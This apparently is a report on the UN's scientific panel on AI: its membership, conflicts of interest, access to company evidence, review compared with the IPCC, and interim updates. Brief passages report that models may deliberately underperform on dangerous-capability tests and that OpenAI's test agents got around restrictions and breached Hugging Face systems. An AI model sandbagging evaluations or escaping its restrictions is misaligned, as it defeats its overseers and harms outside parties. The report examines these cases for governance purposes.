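The General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. Regional balance probably reduces expertise less than expected, because researchers move between countries. Only two members are American, but at least seven work mainly at American universities or companies. Of the eight members from African countries, four hold university posts in Europe or North America. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed from one institution.

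Nationality, however, is a poor guide to what an expert knows about conditions at home. A professor who left Senegal or Egypt years ago may know the research literature as well as any colleague, but may not know how a rural clinic there uses AI. The panel would find it harder to replace members who work in Africa, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda.

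The panel appears to have less expertise in some subjects. In the UN's biographies of its 40 members, only Lior Rokach's mentions cybersecurity and only Leslie Teo's mentions economics. None lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so the members certainly know more than they suggest. Even so, the apparent gaps matter because the panel's first thematic brief was about a security breach by AI agents, and conflicting studies of employment are among the findings it most needs to recheck.

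How useful the same experts will be in 2029 depends on what they contribute. Skill in judging evidence, knowledge of children's rights and the ability to separate cause from correlation should all last, but first-hand knowledge of how companies train and test their models goes out of date about as fast as the models do. The call for candidates covered fields from robotics to international law, so most new issues will fall within some member's general area, though the panel may not have a specialist in them. The resolution has no procedure for replacing a member who leaves or adding one before the term ends.

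Staggered terms would help. If a third of the seats changed hands each year, the panel would gain 13 or 14 people with recent experience and keep about 26 who knew its procedures. Under the present rules, all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, so New York will host it in both 2027 and 2029. The 2027 meeting is in May. If the 2029 meeting is also in May, an entirely new panel would have about three months to write its annual report. The first members had four and a half months and produced only a preliminary report. The resolution does not rule out reappointing some of them, but the Assembly has made no plan to do so.

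The drawback of staggering appointments is that it requires a vote every year, which would give the United States, or any other government, an annual opportunity to contest the names.

### Starting without rules

The UN Panel's 40 members began without instructions on how to work. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. At the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Developing countries had wanted a loose link of this kind for the UN Panel and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence the findings.

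The members wrote their procedures and their report at the same time. They chose their own working groups, and each group found a volunteer to keep it on schedule. They did not create a small editorial group for urgent decisions, or settle what would happen if somebody refused to accept a finding, until a meeting in Madrid in April, with less than three months left. Ressa told the Assembly that they had "roughly a month to argue this all out". Bengio said that most members attended two or three meetings a week.

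That is a lot of work for an unpaid post. It favours people whose employers will give them the time, in practice large companies and well-funded universities, and a panel that published more often would need even more of its members' time. Paying members, or at least paying their employers for their time, might speed up the panel more than shortening the selection process would.

Writing their own rules let the experts start at once, without waiting for government approval, but outsiders could not see those rules. In February, Britain's delegate had urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report did not explain how the members decided what to include when they disagreed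 or how they ranked topics.

These critics, at the AI Policy Lab, pointed out that the report gives most prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The emphasis may well be right, given how fast AI agents have improved since the report. But without a published method, readers cannot tell whether the panel chose its priorities because of the evidence or because of who its members were.

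### Conflicts of interest

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. From the UN's list, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The limit of two members per nationality did not restrict them, because they count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. Several other members founded or run smaller technology firms.

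The case for appointing company researchers is that they know things about current systems that outsiders learn late or never, but critics can object that they help to judge their employers' products and safety claims. Although four people cannot outvote 36, one well-informed objection can soften a sentence in a group that works by consensus. By contrast, the EU (2025) says the experts on its own scientific panel should be independent of any company that provides AI systems.

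The UN Panel relies on disclosure. Members had to declare their financial, professional and personal interests before nomination and must keep the declarations current. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. The public cannot see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, and with the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC also keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish its declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when members must step aside.

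They found the same gap in the information about the panel's funding. The preliminary report names the donors but omits how much each gave, in what form and on what conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

Governments were also wary of the UN's own influence. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and member states did not want to hand the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. But that office helped screen the candidates and now coordinates the secretariat. The United Nations says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a formal separation, because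 the office has its own policies to promote.

The criticism sharpened on 25 September 2026, four days after the panel announced its brief on the security breach. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British outlet Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This does not show that anyone altered a finding. But ties to donors are harder to manage than a job at Meta, because a member can leave the room when the panel discusses their employer, whereas a donor with interests across the industry may have a stake in most of what the panel discusses.

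Accusations like this may undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which governs studies by a network of science academies. A panel that has to publish quickly is especially vulnerable, because it has little time to answer questions about its members while readers are deciding whether to believe its report. Publishing the members' declarations of interests in advance would take very little time, since every member has already had to file one.

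## Getting evidence that AI companies hold

The UN Panel has no right to see anything inside an AI company. It can only assess existing research, and the people who do that research usually need the developer's cooperation. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and they decide who may use each model and when. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. A university researcher outside that group could study Astra's other abilities, but not the ones that most worried OpenAI.

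### Why published test scores are not enough

In its preliminary report, the UN Panel compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard. It wrote that without anything similar for AI, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Some developers now hold back models they consider too risky, but they set the thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them.

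Even if companies published every test score, the scores could mislead, because models may have memorised answers that leaked into their training data or behaved differently after detecting a test. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent leaks, but outsiders must then trust whoever holds the questions.

The panel warned that a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities could do worse on purpose, whether instructed to or on its own. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Researchers can look for deception in a model's internal activity, but the panel thinks developers of closed models will have to give trusted evaluators deeper access for this.

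### Where the months go

Before a result reaches a panel's readers, the company has to obtain it and disclose it, outsiders have to study it, and the panel has to take it in by its evidence cut-off. No documented case covers every stage, but two cases from 2026 give a rough idea of the delays.

The first delay is the time a company keeps a result private. In December, the public learned that AI companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, so the delay was between about ten weeks and six months, depending on when in the summer the discussions began.

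The dates in the UN Panel's list of references give an estimate of the later delays in the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report on the model on 7 April. In May, Mozilla described using the model to make its Firefox browser more secure. The panel cited both in its report on 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic published its report.

| Stage | Case | Time taken |
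|---|---|---|
| Internal result to public disclosure | Weaknesses in cryptography | 10 weeks to 6 months |
| Disclosure to outside study | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 to 8 weeks |
| Outside study to panel's cut-off | Claude Mythos Preview | A few weeks at most |
| Cut-off to publication | UN Panel's preliminary report | 1 to 2 months |

The first delay and the 85 days add up to five to nine months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 in that time. A reader who can tolerate fourfold growth might therefore find a result too old on the day the panel publishes it. The total is rough because it combines two different cases, and the cryptography findings probably stayed private longer than most results because they affect national security. Still, the panel controls only the last two stages, so writing faster would shorten the total by a few weeks.

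Waiting for academic publication would make the delay much longer. METR put its study of time horizons online in March 2025, but the panel's references date the conference version to 2026, at least nine months later. The panel avoids this delay by also citing preprints and companies' web pages. That is probably the right choice for fast-changing subjects, but it means the panel relies on evidence that fewer people have checked, some of it written by the companies it assesses.

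### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and two other American cybersecurity bodies issued a joint warning. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that affected some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

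Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". According to the companies, the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies nonetheless moved their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

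Official sources added little. NIST (2026), the American standards body, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should switch to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance seems to refer to research Anthropic had already published, not to the secret findings.

Experts therefore had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too.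 A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian understands that the people who knew the answer were sworn to secrecy.

If a finance ministry had asked the UN Panel that week how quickly its country's banks should replace their encryption, the panel could have explained the post-quantum standards and what a hurried switch might disrupt. It could not have said which algorithms were weak or how much computing power an attack would take. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, so the ministry's answer depends heavily on how much they would need. The panel could assess only the announcement on that point. Repeating the companies' assurance would carry some risk, since readers might mistake it for the panel's own finding.

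Outsiders had been able to do much more in July, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). It described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model needed about 60 hours for the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The next day, a cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explained how to check the work. Anyone with the code could confirm the HAWK attack, which ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

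Neither of the July findings affected systems in use, which is presumably why Anthropic could publish them. The December findings did affect such systems, and releasing the methods might have helped attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means a panel will often know least about the findings that governments most urgently need to understand.

Access may become harder still. The NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a right to see significant findings first, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A rule like that could shut out nearly all of the UN Panel's members. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked companies to pause such cryptography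 research, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now see much more than the UN Panel does. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR roughly the access its own employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. So evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

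The team has six researchers, who have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

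In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If a delay of a few weeks pushed a finding past an annual panel's evidence cut-off, the finding could have to wait a year for the next report.

A UN body could copy Anthropic's publication terms almost word for word. The right to comment on redactions is especially useful because it lets the body tell readers when something important is missing. Readers still couldn't check the missing material, as with the redacted evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

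Sending the UN Panel's own members into companies would have greater drawbacks. A few members would know things they could not tell the others, who would then have to agree to findings on trust. The company could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Gyges (2026) similarly argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself acknowledges that it shares a building with some people at AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, though an accountant with ties that close to a client might have to give up the audit.

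The UN Panel could avoid some of this by sending every evaluator the same list of questions and comparing the answers. Its members would not need access to secret information, and disagreement between evaluators would be informative. But the panel would still depend on evaluators to whom the companies had chosen to give access.

### Institutes, industry specialists and legal powers

National AI safety and security institutes test models for their governments, sometimes before release, so they can learn of a problem long before the public does. According to VandeHei, the companies told the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others, about their progress on cryptography. The UN Panel could borrow staff from such institutes, or ask them to share results that are not secret. This would make the panel somewhat less independent, since borrowed staff normally return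 to their governments, and a government could decide which results to pass on. An institute that had known about the cryptography findings since the summer would presumably not have been free to tell the panel before December.

The technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, includes specialists from the industries that make and use the chemicals the treaty controls. They know which substitutes work in practice, something outsiders might take years to learn. The UN Panel could similarly put engineers from AI companies on its working groups, much as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed. The engineers could point out that a test is easy to cheat or that a published figure is out of date, without handing over any documents.

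This would bring more conflicts of interest into the panel and would probably yield less than it did for ozone. A chemical company with a good substitute to sell has a reason to talk about it, but an AI company has little reason to let its engineers describe the failures of its own model. The engineers' employment contracts may also forbid it.

Only a legal power could force a company to answer. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, including at the request of the EU's own scientific panel. The General Assembly cannot give the UN Panel such a power over private companies. A friendly government could ask questions on the panel's behalf, but it would decide what to ask and would probably have to keep some of the answers confidential. The United States government is best placed to ask, but it opposes the panel.

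Legal duties also do not guarantee useful evidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU's act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, call for developers to assess serious risks but leave the methods largely undefined. Two companies could therefore comply and still produce assessments that a panel cannot compare. Jackson and colleagues favour independent evaluation with tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. For the UN Panel, the most practical version may be a short public summary in a fixed format, with the date of each result, while evaluators keep the sensitive evidence. The summary would at least show how old the information was, without revealing an attack method.

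### Evidence that needs no access

Much of the evidence governments want is held outside AI companies. The conflicting American and Danish findings on jobs came from data about workers, and studying more countries is probably the best way to resolve the conflict. Whether AI helps in schools depends largely on how teachers use it. An education ministry can survey teachers about whether they use AI and, if not, why. The UN Panel reports that about a third of teachers were using AI as of 2024, and that the rest most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills.

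Languages are an even clearer case. More than 7,000 are spoken worldwide, and AI developers serve only a small fraction well. In Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Any Tigrinya speaker with access to the translation tool can find a mistake like that. Such evidence is scarce because researchers have concentrated on rich countries and on English, and an agreement with OpenAI would not change that focus.

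Company records would still help with some of these subjects. They could show which tasks workers give to AI, perhaps well before any effect appears in employment statistics, but developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Records of energy and water use would also help, since the panel found no standard way of measuring AI's environmental effects.

The UN Panel can therefore do most of its work on jobs, schools and languages without waiting for companies to grant access, though its evidence may still be old. The figures on teachers were about two years old when the panel published them, and replacing them would take money for a new survey rather than permission from a company.

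## Reviewing and approving a report

The UN Panel wrote its preliminary report in four months. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took more than four years to produce its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. More than half of that time came after the first draft, while outside experts and governments commented and the authors revised. An AI panel cannot wait that long, but some of the IPCC's checks take only weeks, and the UN Panel appears to have skipped those too.

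### How the IPCC does it

In each cycle the IPCC produces three main reports (on physical science, the effects of climate change, and cutting emissions) and then a synthesis of them. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), work on a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments approve the outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau chooses among them, looking for a range of views and regions and a mix of new and experienced authors.

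The first draft goes to outside experts, normally for eight weeks. The second goes to experts and governments together, for at least eight more. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who did not write it and check that the authors take the comments seriously. Governments then comment on the summary for policymakers and meet to approve it line by line, consulting the authors so that it stays consistent with the chapters. Governments "accept" the full report without debating each sentence, which means they judge it comprehensive, objective and balanced.

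The 2021 report had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Climate Service Center Germany (2023), and drew on more than 14,000 publications. Most of the dates below come from the IPCC's history of the report, and the numbers of comments come from an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The dates of the online approval session come from GISPRI (2021), a Japanese research institute.

| Date | Step | Comments |
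|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Experts draft the outline | – |
| September 2017 | Governments approve the outline | – |
| 29 April to 23 June 2019 | Experts review the first draft | 23,462 |
| 2 March to 5 June 2020 | Experts and governments review the second draft | 51,387 |
| 31 January 2021 | Evidence cut-off | – |
| 4 May to 20 June 2021 | Governments comment on the summary | 3,158 |
| 26 July to 6 August 2021 | Governments approve the summary line by line | – |
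| 9 August 2021 | Publication | – |

The pandemic accounts for some of this. It added about six weeks to the second review, and the IPCC (2020) moved the cut-off back by four months.

The comments came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. The authors had to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, about 320 replies per author. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies with the finished report, so readers can look up who objected to a passage and why the authors disagreed, which they can't do with the UN Panel's report.

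### Six months of delay, eight years between reports

Only 190 days passed between the evidence cut-off and publication. Governments' final comments and the approval session took 94 of those days, from 4 May to 6 August, although the final comment round produced just 4% of the comments.

For climate science, the late stages of review add little to the age of the evidence, because the IPCC's assessment cycle is much longer. The sixth cycle ran from October 2015 to March 2023, almost seven and a half years, and the fifth took about six and a half. The physical science report before the 2021 one appeared in September 2013. The next will come out in April 2028 at the earliest, when the evidence in the 2021 report will be more than seven years old. Dropping every check after the cut-off for new evidence would have taken about six months off the age of the IPCC's oldest evidence, out of nearly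 eight years.

With yearly reports, the IPCC's 190 days between cut-off and publication would raise the maximum age of the UN Panel's newest evidence from 14 months to 18. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would triple in that time. A reader who can tolerate fourfold growth since the cut-off could then use the report for less than two months after publication.

Fixing the outline early would be even worse. Governments approved the outline of the 2021 report 47 months before it came out. If the UN Panel had needed the same lead time for its July 2026 report, it would have had to settle its outline in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

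The IPCC relaxes its review to keep its reports current. Outside experts finished reviewing the second draft in June 2020, but the authors could add papers that journals accepted over the following eight months, so the newest evidence in the report received the least outside review.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

Governments also decide when the IPCC publishes, and since 2024 they have failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh cycle, which began in July 2023. In all six earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. At a 2025 meeting in Lima, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda said the timetable was normally a procedural matter, "not negotiated by governments", Carbon Brief reported.

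Dozens of countries want all three reports in time for the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which next concludes in November 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on effects and on emissions to come later. They say governments with few specialists need more time to review drafts, and Kenya's representative adds that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work the reports could cite. The French government has complained of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down" the schedule. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, thinks there is clearly obstruction but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate.

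Governments have been arguing for almost three years about when the IPCC should publish its next three reports, but the remaining options are now close together. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules that remained after a meeting in Addis Ababa in October. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. The last of the three reports would come out in September 2028 on the fastest schedule and ten months later, in July 2029, on the slowest.

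Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that the panel needed to decide the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) by the end of 2026. On 4 December, the panel agreed on a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

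If the reports miss the stocktake, governments will probably turn to other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports. So a panel can lose readers to quicker publications even when its scientists are on time. The UN Panel faces less risk of this because the General Assembly asked for a report every year, and the text doesn't need government approval.

### How the AI bodies check their drafts

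While writing the report, members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person once, for three days, and held over 60 online meetings. The Panel had full discretion over the content. Its account of the process mentions no review by outside experts, and describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation" with them afterwards.

The Safety Report's review process is in between. Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. The combined draft then went to the governments' nominees, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The published description includes no requirement for the writers to answer or publish comments. The UK government's principles give the chair the final decision on wording.

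| | IPCC physical science report, 2021 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of planning to publication | 4 years 3 months | About 1 year | 4 months |
| Cut-off to publication | 6 months | 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Outside experts | Two rounds, open to any expert | Early drafts, then the combined draft | None mentioned |
| Governments | Approve the outline and summary | Nominees comment | No role |
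| Final say on wording | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |

The Safety Report shows that outside review fits into a yearly schedule. But its review is weak on independence, because the companies that read the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses, and readers cannot see what changes they asked for. Publishing the comments, as the IPCC does, would largely solve this without delaying the report.

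Some reviewers also had close ties to the writers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, reviewed a report on which one of its own staff was a chapter lead. The IPCC guards against this by not letting anyone serve as review editor for a chapter they wrote. Copying that rule would take no extra time.

### What outside readers catch

Even very thorough review misses errors. The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave a date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers that was far too early, and the mistake survived review by experts and governments. Line-by-line approval could not have caught it, because that step covers only the summary and the mistake was in a chapter.

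The IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review on 31 August 2010, and the IPCC made several changes as a result, according to a briefing by Hicks and Ward. The IPCC's rules now include a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors. The UN Panel could easily adopt a similar protocol, and it has a greater need for one because it writes in four months and will presumably make more mistakes.

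The preliminary report already contains some errors. Its list of 386 references includes at least seven works twice. Two entries on healthcare in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them must be wrong. None of these errors changes a finding, but a few outside readers would have noticed errors like these.

A more serious criticism concerns the definition of AI. The UN Panel describes AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed", and the UN Panel's definition omits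 both that word and any mention of objectives. Salvaggio argues that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from the definition, and that policies based on it will overlook their responsibility. He also notes that the Panel, in the same report, attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

The objection is only partly convincing. A definition of an aircraft need not mention its manufacturer, and the EU's act puts duties on developers in other articles. The UN Panel's sentence about design decisions also shows that its members knew that people make AI systems. But official definitions get copied, as the OECD's was by the EU, and "perceive, learn and act" is poor wording for a government that wants to know whom to hold liable. The Panel could easily have added "people design".

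Salvaggio's article appeared 15 days after the report, and the AI Policy Lab had published its complaints about the missing methods a week before the article. If the UN Panel had posted a draft for three weeks, it would probably have received both criticisms in time to respond. The report was preliminary, so the members can still correct the definition in 2027, but other documents may have adopted it by then.

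### Whether governments should approve the text

The argument for line-by-line approval is that it makes governments share responsibility for the result. A minister whose delegation agreed to a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. This helps in negotiations. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the first stocktake and could push back when countries disputed how far their pledges fell short. The UN Panel has no comparable way to hold governments to its findings, and the United States voted against its members' appointment.

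The argument against having governments approve a report is that they can delay it and weaken its wording. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records that more than 650 people from 135 countries registered for the session that approved the IPCC's last synthesis report, which overran by two days. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia resisted naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Norway weakened language on cutting emissions, and China tried to remove the finding on how far emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. China accepted the same figures in a chart, which suggests that approval is more likely to weaken plain statements than data. The agreed wording can also affect the chapters, because the authors must make them consistent with the summary, although they must list every such change.

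Government approval would have greater drawbacks for an AI panel, and its benefit would be less certain. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 70% during a final government review as long as the IPCC's, which took 94 days. The United States and China would have the most at stake because their companies build nearly all the leading models, and each government could hold up a sentence about its own industry. Ressa has already warned that agreement among 40 experts pulls the findings toward the centre, and agreement among 193 governments would pull them further.

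Governments could instead comment without a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that an advisory council review the UN Panel's annual report and add footnotes. The IPCC already does something similar with its technical papers, which restate material from its main reports. Governments have at least four weeks for final comments, but nobody approves the text, and a footnote can record a view that the paper does not otherwise reflect. Footnotes also show who disagreed, which a negotiated sentence hides.

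If governments and outside experts reviewed the UN Panel's draft during the same four weeks, and its members then took two weeks to revise it, the report's oldest evidence would be about six weeks older at publication. That delay seems acceptable for a yearly report, but probably not for an urgent brief.

### A consensus process at NeurIPS

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) would give the job of building consensus to researchers, through the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani helped write the 2026 Safety Report and regards that series as the best available synthesis of the evidence. But he distinguishes collecting evidence from getting a field to agree on what it means, and he wrote, before the UN Panel existed, that nobody was doing the second for AI policy.

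One proposal is for NeurIPS, an AI conference, to adopt the IPCC's way of reaching agreement. Working groups would meet repeatedly and try to agree through argument rather than by vote. If they couldn't agree, they would state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities, or set out the competing views. NeurIPS already has a reputation among scientists and uses an online system, OpenReview, where reviewers comment on papers and authors reply.

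Bommasani concedes that AI companies are heavily represented among NeurIPS's attendees, leaders and funders. He thinks the conference can manage this the way it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because a statement on whether AI companies need outside audits would affect the employers of many attendees. NeurIPS also brings together AI researchers, who have no special expertise in Danish employment records or how children learn to read.

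The UN Panel might find reviewers through OpenReview. It could post the technical chapters of a draft there for a few weeks and invite people who build and test models to find the mistakes. It would have to limit the number of comments, because it has only 40 members to answer them, all unpaid. If each member answered 320 comments, the IPCC's rate, the panel could handle about 12,800.

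## Publishing updates between full reports

A panel that reports once a year can publish shorter documents in between. It can update its findings on a schedule, write a brief in response to an event, continuously revise one document, or write a commissioned special report on one question. These options take very different amounts of time.

| Form | Example | What prompted it | Time to publication |
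|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled update | Safety Report's first Key Update, October 2025 | The age of the last edition | 9 months after that edition |
| Event brief | UN Panel's brief on AI agents, September 2026 | A disclosure by OpenAI | 62 days |
| Living guideline | World Health Organization's advice on remdesivir, November 2020 | A trial result | 36 days |
| Special report | IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, October 2018 | A request from governments | 34 months |

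### The Safety Report's Key Updates

The Safety Report's writers gave up on a purely annual schedule within a year. In October 2025, they published a "Key Update" to the January edition because, Bengio wrote in the foreword, AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered what AI systems could do and what that meant for several risks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) lists some of the changes.

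| Measure | Around January 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 75% | 85% |
| 50% time horizon | about 40 minutes | over 2 hours (August) |
| Working attacks on known software flaws, first attempt | under 10% | almost 30% |

The update also changed the explanation for progress. In January, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were new and their importance was uncertain. By October, all the major developers were training such models, and most of the gains had come from better training methods and more computing power during use, not from larger training runs. A government planning to identify risky models by the size of their training runs would have wanted to know this before the next edition. Some other claims were almost unchanged, such as the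 claim that AI had had little effect on overall employment and wages.

The second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published under the same title in November, covered safeguards. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Developers had made models somewhat harder to manipulate, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past the defences about half the time. Methods for preventing misuse of models that anyone can download were immature, and these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

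The updates were shorter than the full report and needed fewer writers. The contributor lists name 18 for the first update and 13 for the second, compared with more than 30 for the full 2026 edition. Nominees from 30 countries still gave technical feedback on both updates, so the writers did not save time by leaving governments out.

The timing could have been better, though. Readers waited nine months for the first update, then got a second update and a new edition within about four months. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the new edition to 3 February, 70 days after the second update. If time horizons double every four months, a reader who can tolerate fourfold growth can use evidence for eight months after its cut-off. A report whose evidence is two months old when it appears therefore needs a successor within six months.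 The second update did not meet that need because it covered a different subject. A single update on capabilities in July would have served such a reader better.

The series then seems to have stopped. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, counts two updates since January 2025, and no third seems to have appeared by early December. Bengio's work for the UN Panel may be part of the reason. The Safety Report's readers have had no update for ten months, in a year when AI progressed faster than in the year that prompted the updates.

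### The UN Panel's first brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The UN Panel had released its preliminary report on 1 July, too early to cover the incident.

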